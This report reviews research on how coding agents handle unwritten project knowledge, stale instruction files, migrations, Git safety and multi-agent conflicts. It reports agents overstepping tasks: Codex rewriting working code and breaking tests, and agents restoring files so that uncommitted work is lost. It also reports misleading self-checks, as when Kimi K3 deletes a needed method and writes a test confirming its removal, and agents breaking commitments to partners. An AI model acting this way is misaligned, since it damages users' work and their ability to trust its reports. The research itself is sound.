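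Rules about which parts of the code may use which others are less reliable than paths. Ghimire and Damian found that existing code broke 33 of 184 such rules on the day they were written. One project's file told agents not to use MUI, a library of ready-made buttons and menus, because the team was removing it, but the code still imported MUI in 132 places at the time. Rules like this describe the project the team wants, and most of the files include no note explaining this.

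Agents tend to follow the instruction file when it conflicts with the code. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages while every module used a logging tool. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project and followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

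Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Mohammadi and colleagues saw the same preference for the file in all 39 of their trials on this question, and conclude that an outdated conventions file is worse than no file.

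Xu and Wu's explanation is that the model receives the instruction file as an instruction but the code as tool output. AI companies train models to give tool output less authority, so that a stranger can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. To test this, the researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report every conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote working code.

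This remedy assumes that the file is outdated rather than the code, as was the case in all 40 projects. It could backfire in the project that is removing MUI, where an agent that followed the code instead of the file would add to the 132 existing uses of the library. Ghimire and Damian suggest that a team write down the goal of such a rule, the current exceptions and the direction of change. An agent could then see that the team wants to get rid of the old code.

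### How does vendors' advice compare with the evidence?

Vendors encourage developers to include a project overview in instruction files, and many files have one. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether this helps agents find the relevant code by counting the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the real fix had changed. Instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with them because it searched for the instruction file and read it again, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

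Vendors also recommend generating the file with `/init`, but Gloaguen and colleagues advise against generated files for now. Using a stronger model or a different vendor's prompt to write the file made no consistent difference.

Generated files did help in one test, in which the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects. The pass rate was then 2.7% higher on average with a generated file than without one. This suggests that generated files mostly repeat existing documentation. The test is weaker evidence that they help projects that never had documentation, because the agents wrote the files while the documentation was still there.

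Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit instruction files to what an agent needs and can't find in the README, the project's introductory document. Their main example is unusual conventions. The evidence supports this advice better than it supports writing a general overview, although none of these studies compared such short files with longer ones.

Claude Code's documentation asks users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated lines. The evidence on stale files supports this advice, but the work is hard to delegate to a model. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested how well models could find the 47 outdated statements in one project's instructions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found about half in a single pass. Nine passes by three models found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that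 could be recognised only from the Git history.

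## What do developers know about a project that its files do not say?

Developers don't write down most of what they know about a project, so it isn't in the instruction file. They carry it as a mental model of how the system works, why its makers built it that way and how it will develop. They pass it on mostly by talking, and an agent can work out only part of it from the code.

### Naur's theory-building view

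In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program's text and documents are secondary. He used the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

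According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that its documents can't fully support. The programmer can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world and why it is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can also see which existing features the change resembles, and so where it belongs.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. Group B received the full program text, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities described at length in those documents and would have ruined the design's simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly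 and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may still run, but nobody can change it intelligently. New programmers can learn the theory by working alongside people who have it, but Naur called rebuilding it from documentation alone "strictly impossible".

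### Do coding agents refute Naur?

A coding agent usually has less information than group B had, because it gets the text without group A's advice. Yet agents routinely make working changes to projects they have just opened, and the best ones pass nearly every task on some benchmarks.

Naur had allowed for this, although it looks like a refutation. He pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some fit the theory of the program and others are patches that make the next change harder, but tests of the finished feature don't show which is which.

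A fairer test would repeat the compiler story with an agent as group B. The agent would get the code and the documents and make a long series of changes. The original developers would then judge how well each change fitted the design, without knowing whether the agent or a colleague had made it. If the agent's changes fitted as well as the colleagues' did, and the program was still easy to change after several years' worth of work, that would be strong evidence against the claim that nobody can rebuild a theory from text.

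The existing evidence is less direct. Shaw's conference keynote *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes several recent papers that used AI to work out a system's architecture from its code. The tools mostly succeeded in finding the modules and the dependencies between them, but mostly failed to find the abstractions that had led the developers to that structure, as Naur would have predicted.

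Naur's argument that a programmer's theory cannot be written down at all is weaker than his observations. He compares seeing that a new demand resembles an old feature to recognising a face or a tune. He says nobody can reduce that to rules, so nobody can write it down. But neural networks now recognise faces without being given rules, so the lack of rules doesn't show that a machine couldn't acquire a theory.

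Group A also explained what it knew easily enough once it saw group B's proposals, but it hadn't managed to answer every possible question in advance. Perhaps the theory can be put into words after all, but there is far too much of it to write down, and the people who hold it can't tell which part someone else needs until they see that person make a mistake. That would be enough to cause trouble for an agent working overnight, when nobody is there to see its mistakes.

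### Which questions were hardest to answer?

Two studies at Microsoft in the 2000s looked at how developers acquired such knowledge. For *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed developers twice and interviewed 11 of them. In the first survey, 104 developers rated 19 possible problems. The largest share, 66%, said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem. Only 17% said the same about understanding code they had written a while ago.

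In the second survey, 82% of respondents agreed that it takes a lot of effort to understand "why the code is implemented ...", and 73% said the same about whether someone had written the code as a temporary workaround. Fewer said this about how the code works (69%) or what it is trying to accomplish (62%).

Developers turned to the code first. Of the time they spent trying to understand it, 42% went to reading it, 20% to running it in a debugger, and 16% to looking at the history of changes. When that failed, they usually asked a teammate in person instead of consulting the design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date. Almost every team had a "historian," often the lead developer, who took such questions.

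After getting an answer, developers hardly ever wrote it down. Even adding a code comment could mean another round of review and tests. Some also felt that what they had learned wasn't authoritative enough to record, or worried that signing the comment would make them look like the expert.

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched 17 developers in 90-minute sessions and sorted the information they looked for into 21 types. Colleagues were the most frequent source, especially for questions about design, because in most cases only they had the knowledge. One developer described long meetings that ended in agreement, but said "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Work stalled when the right person was away, and 15 of the 17 developers put off decisions because they lacked design knowledge.

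The question that most often went unanswered was which code had caused the program to be in a particular state, followed by why the code was implemented a certain way. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010) reports that developers put off or gave up about three in five searches for the cause of a program state, but only about one in seven searches for what their colleagues had been doing.

Agents are well equipped to answer the first of these hard questions because they can run the program, but that doesn't help them with the second.

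Both studies describe a single company about twenty years ago. Teams now hold more of their discussions online, but the written record still seems to leave out much of the reasoning behind changes. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026), Sun, Saha and colleagues read the issues, pull requests, reviews and code comments connected with 63 commits from five popular open-source Java projects. They found a statement of what the change was meant to achieve for 61 commits, why it was needed for 34, and which alternatives the developers had considered for 9. They found no constraints on the solution for any of the commits. They didn't search chats or mailing lists, which may contain more, but an agent would miss those too unless the team had connected it to them.

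### What kinds of knowledge are missing?

**Reasons for decisions.** OkHttp, a library that programs use to make web requests, once dropped support for ALPN, a feature that lets a program and a server agree on a protocol. In the commit message, the developers mentioned only that they were dropping it. Sun and colleagues found the reason in a code comment and two issue reports about a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash the program. An agent that had read only the commit message might have put the feature back when a user asked for it. Nearly half of the commits in Sun and colleagues' sample had no stated need for the change.

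Developers know which solutions they rejected and why. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) gives the example of an application that logs users out during long operations. The developers had considered an obvious fix, making each login last 24 hours, but rejected it because it broke the security policy. Rejected ideas leave no trace in the code, so an agent fixing the same bug could easily choose the 24-hour login, and the tests would probably pass.

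**Unwritten agreements between modules.** Shaw retells a case from a semiconductor factory. A developer's component measured the wafers and collected some data for internal use. When he changed what it collected, other users complained because they depended on data he had never published. Fixing a bug could cause similar trouble if users had adjusted their software to compensate for it.

**Priorities.** In one conversation that Ko and colleagues recorded, a developer's teammate said they could postpone a repair, and the developer objected that the fault was "a totally broken experience for the user". An agent could find that fault and several ways to repair it, but the project's files don't show how this team weighs its release date against its users' annoyance. That may change by next month, as may the list of half-finished work.

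### PRAXIS, or learning by practising

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how missing knowledge affects agents. It used KoCo-Bench, a set of tasks from projects in specialised areas such as reinforcement learning. An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 in the OpenHands harness solved 19.1% of the tasks.

The researchers then gave the agent the source code of everything the correct solution relied on, so it no longer had to search. This raised the share solved to about 23%, a relative gain of only 19.9%. Having the agent explore the project and add summaries of what it learned gave a relative gain of just 4.8%.

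In one of the tasks, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for documents. The engine stores an embedding of each passage and compares it with an embedding of the user's question. The agent's function ran without errors and followed the patterns in the surrounding code, but it failed every test because it broke two unwritten contracts:

- The project wraps each question in a fixed template before computing its embedding. Passages need the same template, or the two sets of embeddings won't match properly. The agent embedded the passages as they were.
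- Other parts of the project look up the language model they should use in a shared register. The new function had to enter its model there. The agent passed the model only to the engine, so the other parts silently fell back on a default one.

Jiang and colleagues identify three properties of tacit knowledge from cases like this. It is latent, meaning it comes to light when someone writes incorrect code. It is spread over several interdependent pieces of code. And an agent that lacks it doesn't detect that it is missing. In the example, the agent never looked for either contract and submitted its work with full confidence.

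Their method, also called PRAXIS, has the agent practise on the project before it gets any real tasks:

1. PRAXIS picks existing functions that contain rules specific to the project, that many other functions call, or that call many others.
2. A language model writes a description and test inputs for each function. PRAXIS then removes the function's code.
3. The agent writes its own version, and PRAXIS runs both versions on the same inputs. The agent sees where the results differ and tries again, for up to three rounds. If it still hasn't matched the original, it gets to see the original code.
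4. The agent turns its mistakes into notes. Each note contains a rule, the situation where the rule applies, the evidence for it, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
5. PRAXIS attaches each note to the function it came from. It also copies the note along the project's dependency graph, up to four links away, wherever a model judges it relevant.
6. During a real task, whenever the agent searches for, reads or edits a function, PRAXIS adds that function's notes to the tool's output, without waiting for the agent to look for them. It leaves out notes with a confidence below 0.7.

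When several notes express the same rule, PRAXIS merges them and gives the merged note a higher confidence score. For two notes with confidences *a* and *b*, the new score is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Notes scoring 0.5 and 0.6 each fall below the cut-off, but the merged note scores 0.8 and passes. The formula treats the notes as independent evidence, which is a strong assumption when the same model wrote both.

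The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| OpenHands alone | 19.1% |
| OpenCollab, the best rival method | 27.5% |
| PRAXIS with notes from reading the code, without practice | 27.5% |
| PRAXIS with notes the agent retrieves through an embedding search | 28.2% |
| Full PRAXIS | 32.1% |

Full PRAXIS solved 16.7% more tasks than OpenCollab, but the absolute lead is small. The percentages fit a benchmark of 131 tasks, on which PRAXIS would have solved 42 and OpenCollab 36. The benefit also varied greatly with the model. In the same harness, PRAXIS raised GPT-5.5's score from 16.0% to 42.8%, but Qwen3.6-Plus's only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

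In Jiang and colleagues' results, the version of PRAXIS that took its notes from reading, without practice, achieved 8.4 of the full 13.0 percentage points of improvement over OpenHands. This doesn't support their conclusion that nobody can recover tacit knowledge by analysing source code directly. Much of the useful knowledge was apparently available to a model that looked for it beforehand, though PRAXIS still had to deliver it at the right moment.

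Shaw distinguishes implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and people may never have put into words. Much of what PRAXIS finds is implicit by that definition. The template contract, for example, is implicit because an agent that happened to read how the project handles questions could have guessed how to handle passages.

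This counts somewhat against Naur, because the agent rebuilt part of a program's theory with no help from the people who wrote the program. But that part was limited to how to write code that fits in with the existing code. Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 notes and found that 34.7% were business rules, 24.0% were patterns for using the project's functions, 22.7% were contracts between components and 14.7% were conventions for handling errors. The few others were about style.

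This kind of practice is unlikely to reveal which alternatives the developers rejected or what their priorities were, because the agent learns mainly from differences in output. The agent also treats the original function as correct, so it will record any old mistake in that function as a rule.

### What developers report about working with agents

People who build coding agents describe the same gap. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations and surveyed another 80. One interviewee said that some knowledge is passed on only by word of mouth. A person can ask a developer why the code looks the way it does, but "the model has no way to ask". Many agents can in fact ask their user questions, but the user may not know the answers.

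In an often-cited trial from early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. METR named the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects as one of several likely causes, but the trial couldn't separate its effect from that of other causes, such as the unreliability of the models.

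Newer tools don't seem to cause that slowdown. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with newer tools, and newly recruited developers 4% less, though either figure could be due to chance. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, since many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Of the 20 people whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 16 said that agents had sped up their programming and none reported a slowdown. Developers presumably hadn't since written down much more of what they knew, so the missing knowledge can't fully explain the 2025 result.

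Faster programming leads teams to accept code before anyone understands it well enough to explain or safely change it. Lyu and colleagues call this new problem comprehension debt. One interviewee said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have started to give up reading them. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spoke to eight developers who regularly use agents. The developers similarly complained that after many edits by an agent, it was hard to tell whether the code still matched the workflow they had in mind.

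In Naur's terms, such a program may never have been alive, because no programmer ever held its theory. If an agent asked about it, nobody would know the answer. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues suggests keeping the specifications and tests and regenerating the code when needed. Naur also recommended discarding a dead program's text and starting again, but he wanted a new team to do this so that its members would build their own theory, which they would not do if an agent regenerated the code.

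### Can teams write the reasons down?

Some teams keep architecture decision records, a format that Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. Each record briefly describes the context of a major decision, the decision itself and its consequences. A record might explain why a team chose one database over another. Somebody has to write these records and keep them up to date, and they rarely cover smaller choices, such as how one function handles errors.

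Stetsenko's proposal, Lore, puts such smaller decisions into commit messages. The author of a commit adds labelled lines to the end of the message, in a format that Git can already search. In the login example, the lines include the following:

- **Constraint:** the login service offers no way to check whether a login is still valid.
- **Rejected:** making logins last 24 hours, because of the security policy.
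- **Directive:** the code catches a wide range of errors on purpose, so don't narrow it without checking how the login service behaves.
- **Not-tested:** what happens when the login service is slow to start.

Other labels record the author's confidence and how hard the change would be to reverse. Before editing a file, an agent would look up all the labeled lines in the file's history.

A commit message stays attached to the change it describes, so it can't become separated from that change as another document can. It can still become misleading. If the security policy changes, the old rejection will remain in the history, and someone will have to notice that it no longer applies.

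Stetsenko expects agents to write most of these messages, with people only reviewing them. This would remove one obstacle that LaToza and colleagues found, the effort of recording an answer. But an agent can report only the alternatives it considered and the constraints it came across. If the team ruled out an idea at a meeting, the agent can't record that unless someone has told it. It might also give a plausible but false reason, and a hurried reviewer could approve it.

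There is no evidence yet on whether Lore works. Stetsenko proposes a six-month comparison of two teams on the same project, one using Lore and one using ordinary commit messages. It would measure, among other things, how often agents propose ideas that the team has already rejected.

Argus, a tool by Sun and colleagues, by contrast requires nothing new from developers. It uses a language model to collect the reasons for a change from issues, pull requests and comments, then summarises them. On 50 test commits, it found 93.2% of the sentences in which developers had given a goal, a need or an alternative, though only 51.4% of the sentences it picked out were relevant. Twelve Java programmers found the summaries useful. An agent could have used a tool like this to learn why OkHttp dropped ALPN, but such a tool can't help with the many commits whose reasons nobody recorded.

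In Lyu and colleagues' survey of people who build agents, 83.8% rated it effective to turn recurring knowledge, such as past pitfalls and historical constraints, into skills that agents can reuse. This figure reflects opinion, however, and experiments with instruction files have so far found little effect on pass rates.

Ko and colleagues suspected that trying to record all design knowledge would fail, because much of it would go out of date before anyone read it. They suggested recording it on demand instead. With a coding agent, a natural time to do this is when a developer corrects the agent, because the developer has just explained something that the files didn't make clear. The agent can then save the explanation where later sessions will find it. But this requires someone to be there to notice the mistake.

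## How can an agent tell what is unfinished or about to change?

A developer who joins a team usually hears within a few days which parts of the project are about to change. An agent has to look for this information in every session. It can find most unfinished work if it runs in the right place and thinks to check, but it can find plans only if somebody wrote them down and gave the agent access.

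### Where to look

| Place | What may be there | How an agent can look |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted changes | Edits that a developer is in the middle of | `git status` and `git diff`, on that developer's machine only |
| Stashes | Edits that somebody set aside with `git stash` | `git stash list`, on the same machine only |
| Branches | Commits that nobody has merged yet | `git branch --all`, which misses branches that a colleague hasn't uploaded |
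| Open pull requests | Proposed changes and the discussion about them | GitHub's website or command-line tool, with network access and permission |
| Half-completed migrations | An old and a new way of doing the same thing | A code search finds both but may not show which is new |
| Disabled features | Finished or half-finished code behind a switch that is off | A code search finds the switch, but an outside service may hold its current setting |
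| Issues and roadmaps | Planned work and deadlines | A connection to the issue tracker, or a file in the repository |
| Chat | Decisions and the reasons for them | A connection to the chat service, if the agent may read that channel |
| People's heads | Whatever nobody wrote down | Asking |

What an agent can see depends on where it runs. A cloud agent typically works from a fresh copy of the shared repository, so it can't see colleagues' uncommitted changes or stashes.

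### Forty old uses and six new ones

An agent can easily misread a half-completed migration. In an invented example, an online shop's team is replacing its email function, `send_mail`, with a newer one called `notify`. Six parts of the code use `notify`, and 40 still use `send_mail`. A developer asks an agent to add a feature that emails customers whose parcels are late. The agent searches for existing code that sends email and copies `send_mail` because it is more common. The tests pass, but the team now has 41 parts to convert instead of 40.

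The agent could have found several clues:

- **Commit dates.** All six uses of `notify` are from the past five weeks, and nobody has added a use of `send_mail` since spring. In four of the six cases, the commit that added `notify` also removed `send_mail`. The command `git log -S send_mail` lists the commits that added or removed the name.
- **A deprecation note.** A comment above `send_mail` tells programmers to use `notify` in new code.
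- **An open issue.** Its title is "Replace send_mail with notify", and it has a checklist of 46 parts, with six ticked.

The dates alone are weak evidence. The six new uses might be left over from an experiment that the team gave up, in which case copying the majority would be right. The count would be 40 to 6 either way. The commits that replaced one function with the other are better evidence, and the open issue is the best because it gives both the direction of the change and the work that remains. If the team had agreed on the change only in conversation, the agent would have had to rely on the dates.

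An agent that recognises a migration can also do too much by converting the other 40 parts without being asked. Xu and Wu saw something similar in the 20 runs where Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file. Codex removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, although the task was only to add a feature.

### Can agents tell obsolete code from code that is still needed?

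When a migration ends, somebody has to remove the old code without breaking anything that still depends on it. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this. The researchers took the current versions of 34 popular Python projects and put back code that the developers had deleted. For example, the developers of Jedi, a tool that analyses Python code, had removed a helper function when they stopped supporting Python 2. The researchers kept only cases where the old code made at least one test file fail, leaving 200 tasks. On average, the agent had to find and delete 257 lines across 16 files.

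GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, got all the tests to pass in 23% of the tasks. It deleted 76.2% of the obsolete lines on average, but the lines it missed or wrongly removed usually left at least one test failing. In almost all of its failed runs, it submitted its work rather than running out of time.

The models kept obsolete code in some cases and deleted code that was still needed in others. In a Jedi task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and added a matching method to restore it. In explainshell, a website that explains shell commands, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed. It then wrote a test to check that the method was gone, and the test passed.

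Agents also left much more obsolete code in place when nobody asked them to clean up. On a subset of 40 tasks, the researchers replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to repair the software. The table shows the average share of obsolete lines each model deleted.

| Model | Asked to clean up | Asked only to repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% |
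| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% |

The share of failing test files that the models repaired changed much less, so the models often repaired those files but left the old code in place.

RepoClean tests only what an agent can infer from the code. The researchers removed the Git history, including the commits that had deleted the old code, and gave every file the same date, so the agent lacked clues it would have in a real project. But in RepoClean the agent can see from failing tests that something is wrong, while obsolete code in real projects often breaks nothing. The 23% therefore doesn't measure how often agents misjudge old code in ordinary work.

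### How an agent can damage uncommitted work

Several common Git commands can destroy uncommitted edits, and they look much like harmless ones. *Git-Assistant* (2026) notes that `git reset` can either discard or preserve changes in the working folder, depending on how it is used. *AuthorityLens* (2026) says that restoring a file from a commit replaces its uncommitted contents, whereas stashing saves them first.

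Suppose a developer is halfway through rewriting `checkout.py` when an agent starts another task in the same folder. The agent runs the tests, finds that `checkout.py` fails and restores the last committed version, which deletes the developer's work. The agent might instead stash the edits to get a clean starting point, but the harness compacts the conversation before the agent restores them. The edits are still in the stash, but the developer may not know to look there.

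An agent can also mix its own changes with the developer's. If it finishes by running `git add .` and committing, its commit will include the developer's half-written code. A reviewer then can't easily tell which lines belong to the task, and undoing the agent's commit would undo the developer's edits too.

Git refuses some operations that would overwrite uncommitted changes. In a test task described in *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a user had made changes to a website, switched branches and could no longer find them. The agent saw that only one branch existed, so it checked the reflog, Git's local record of the commits the user had recently been on, and found the missing commit. It then tried to copy that commit onto the main branch. Git refused because this would have overwritten local changes, and printed advice to commit or stash them first. The agent applied the changes by hand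 instead.

The agent could recover the user's work because it was in a commit. Some harnesses keep their own copies of uncommitted edits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one, OpenDev, which saves a snapshot of the project in a separate, hidden repository at every step where the agent modifies files. The user can then undo the agent's changes with one command, even if nobody had committed anything. Because OpenDev builds its snapshots with `git add`, they normally leave out files that Git is set to ignore, such as a developer's private settings.

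### Separate working copies

Giving the agent its own folder is safer. Git can create a worktree, a second working folder that shares the repository's history but has its own files and usually its own branch. If the agent restores or deletes a file in its worktree, the developer's copy doesn't change.

A new worktree matches a commit, so it doesn't contain the developer's uncommitted edits. Suppose the developer has renamed `total` to `amount` throughout the shop's code but hasn't committed the change. An agent in a fresh worktree sees only `total` and uses it. Its code passes every test there but breaks once the developer's changes are merged. The agent might also start fixing a bug that the developer has already half fixed. The worktree also lacks files that Git ignores, so tests that need a local settings file may not run.

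Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, describes an agent that works around the first of these problems:

1. For each task, the harness creates a new branch and worktree.
2. It copies the developer's uncommitted changes into the worktree and commits them there as a baseline.
3. The agent does its work on top of the baseline.
4. At the merge, the harness replays only the changes made after the baseline, so the developer's edits stay out of the result.

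The agent thus sees the project as the developer currently has it, but its work may depend on unfinished code. If the developer later drops the renaming, the agent's new code will refer to an `amount` that doesn't exist. When KISS Sorcar can't create a worktree, for instance because the project doesn't use Git, it works directly in the developer's folder, so its changes are no longer kept separate from the developer's.

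Worktrees keep files apart, but *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that they don't establish that two planned changes are compatible. In the email example, an agent in a perfectly isolated worktree would still have used `send_mail`.

### Why do projects turn down agents' pull requests?

Rejected pull requests give some idea of how often agents do work that the project doesn't need. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examines 600 rejected pull requests by five agents. Of these, 142 duplicated work in another pull request and 24 proposed features that the maintainers didn't want. By comparison, 99 failed the project's automated checks and 19 were incorrect. The largest group, 228, closed without meaningful human review.

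Not all of these duplicates arose because an agent failed to check for existing work. One maintainer closed a pull request because a later one had combined several changes, which the agent could hardly have foreseen. A developer may also have given the same task to several agents and kept the best result. The "unwanted" group is mixed too, since it includes a proposal whose reviewer objected mainly to its size.

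Other studies found smaller shares. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' rejected pull requests with people's. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covered only bug fixes, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered only Claude Code.

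| Rejected pull requests | Overtaken by other work | Inactive | No stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 545 by agents (Nakashima and colleagues) | 9.2% | 7.5% | 69.0% |
| 109 by people (Nakashima and colleagues) | 15.6% | 2.8% | 62.4% |
| 306 bug fixes by agents (Abujadallah and colleagues) | 5.9% | 17.3% | 49.3% |
| 92 by Claude Code (Watanabe and colleagues) | 12.0% | 2.2% | 64.1% |

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found no visible reason for 33.1% of 353 rejections, even after excluding pull requests that no person had commented on. They attributed 35.7% to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to causes such as duplication, replacement and inactivity. Because so many rejections were unexplained, the last two percentages are probably too low, by an unknown amount.

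The inactivity figures partly reflect how one product works. Cognition's agent, Devin, can close its own pull requests after seven days without activity. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejections but at most 3.7% of any other agent's.

Other work overtook rejected pull requests from people more often than those from agents, and 5.5% of the people's had become obsolete, compared with 0.7% of the agents'. The human sample is small (5.5% is six pull requests), but there is no sign in it that agents are worse than people at avoiding work that somebody else is doing. Human contributors to open-source projects often don't know the maintainers' plans either. An employee who talks to the team every day would be a fairer comparison for a company's agent, but these studies didn't include such a group.

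All these agents are also now old. Watanabe and colleagues collected pull requests from February to April 2025. The other four studies share a dataset that ends in August 2025, so their samples may overlap. Current agents write better code, which should reduce failures caused by bugs but not necessarily the duplicates.

### Connecting an agent to the issue tracker

Teams that have written down their plans can give the agent access to them. Many agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data, such as an issue tracker. Some can also read chat. According to Sen, Claude Code and Cursor connect to Slack, and Cursor also connects to Microsoft Teams.

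With such a connection, the agent in the email example could have searched the tracker for `send_mail` and found the open issue. It could also have listed the open pull requests to see whether somebody was already working on late parcels. None of the rejection studies compared agents with and without this access, so they can't show how many duplicates it would prevent. Nakashima and colleagues attributed only two of the 545 rejections to an agent's lack of access to information such as private data or another repository. But they counted only cases where the discussion made the cause clear, and a maintainer who closes a duplicate has no reason to mention what the agent could read.

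Even with access, an agent may not recognise related work. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict from titles and descriptions which pairs of open pull requests would end up changing the same file. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, the model would rate the first as more likely about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking for shared files would also miss most possible duplicates of one kind, since 79.6% of the 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles had no changed file in common.

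Trackers can also be wrong or incomplete. An open issue may describe a change nobody plans to make, or the team may have finished the work and forgotten to close the issue. And the team never records some decisions there, such as the one to delete `parse_date`.

### What happens when several agents work at once?

Agents themselves now create much of the unfinished work that other agents need to know about. In the 2025 data, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same project. They describe three kinds of conflict that can result:

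- **Textual:** both agents changed the same lines, or one changed a file that the other deleted. Git detects this and stops the merge.
- **Build:** one agent made a function require an extra input, while the other added code that calls it the old way. Git merges the two, but the program no longer compiles.
- **Semantic:** the merged program compiles but behaves wrongly, because the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions.

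The researchers measured only the first kind. They took one pair of simultaneous pull requests from each of several hundred projects and tried to merge them with Git. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs by the same agent product and 41.7% of the pairs by different products. In 26.8% of the conflicting files, one agent had deleted what the other had changed, and in 15.1% both had created a new file with the same name.

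The same researchers later found the evidence too weak to conclude that different products work badly together. In the 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Mixed-product pairs made up only 0.5% of all simultaneous pairs.

Subramanian and colleagues also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two agents hadn't edited any of the same files. This can happen when one branch is older than the other. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and agent B on Friday. B's branch includes everything the team merged during the week. When Git combines the two branches, it compares both with Monday's version, so the team's changes count as part of B's side and can clash with A's edits. The conflict then occurs because A's copy is out of date. Git can test a pair of branches for textual conflicts in a fraction of a second, so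 a harness could check every pair while the agents work.

Another option is to delay tasks that are likely to change the same files. In a simulation based on the pull requests of 97 projects, doing one task at a time avoided every file overlap but made the whole job take 167% longer. Delaying only the tasks that a model predicted would overlap avoided about 92% of the overlaps and made the job take 65% longer.

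*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same project. Each worked in its own copy and could message the other at any time. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both features working in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both. Messaging reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Agents left questions unanswered, didn't stick to what they had said they would change, and had wrong assumptions about their partner's plans even though they could have asked.

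Those figures need some correction because the models are now old and *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. But a later report from the benchmark's own team (CooperBench, 2026) still found problems with GPT-5.5. When two agents could fetch each other's code, they sometimes both ended up with the same feature and lost the other one. Putting one agent in charge of combining the work resolved most conflicts, but when such a team failed, it was usually because that agent had combined the work badly.

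Firm rules may work better than conversation. In Du and colleagues' system, agents propose rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface, and the harness enforces the rules that the group adopts. The researchers tested such rules on new agents that hadn't been present for the original problems. The new agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of test cases without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. *Claim Plane* proposes an earlier check, in which each agent declares what it intends to change before it writes anything, so that a control program can refuse plans that clash.

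Using one agent is often the simplest solution. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from scratch, alone or with subagents that shared a folder. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well.

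## How much does it help to ask a person, and is it better to ask before or during the work?

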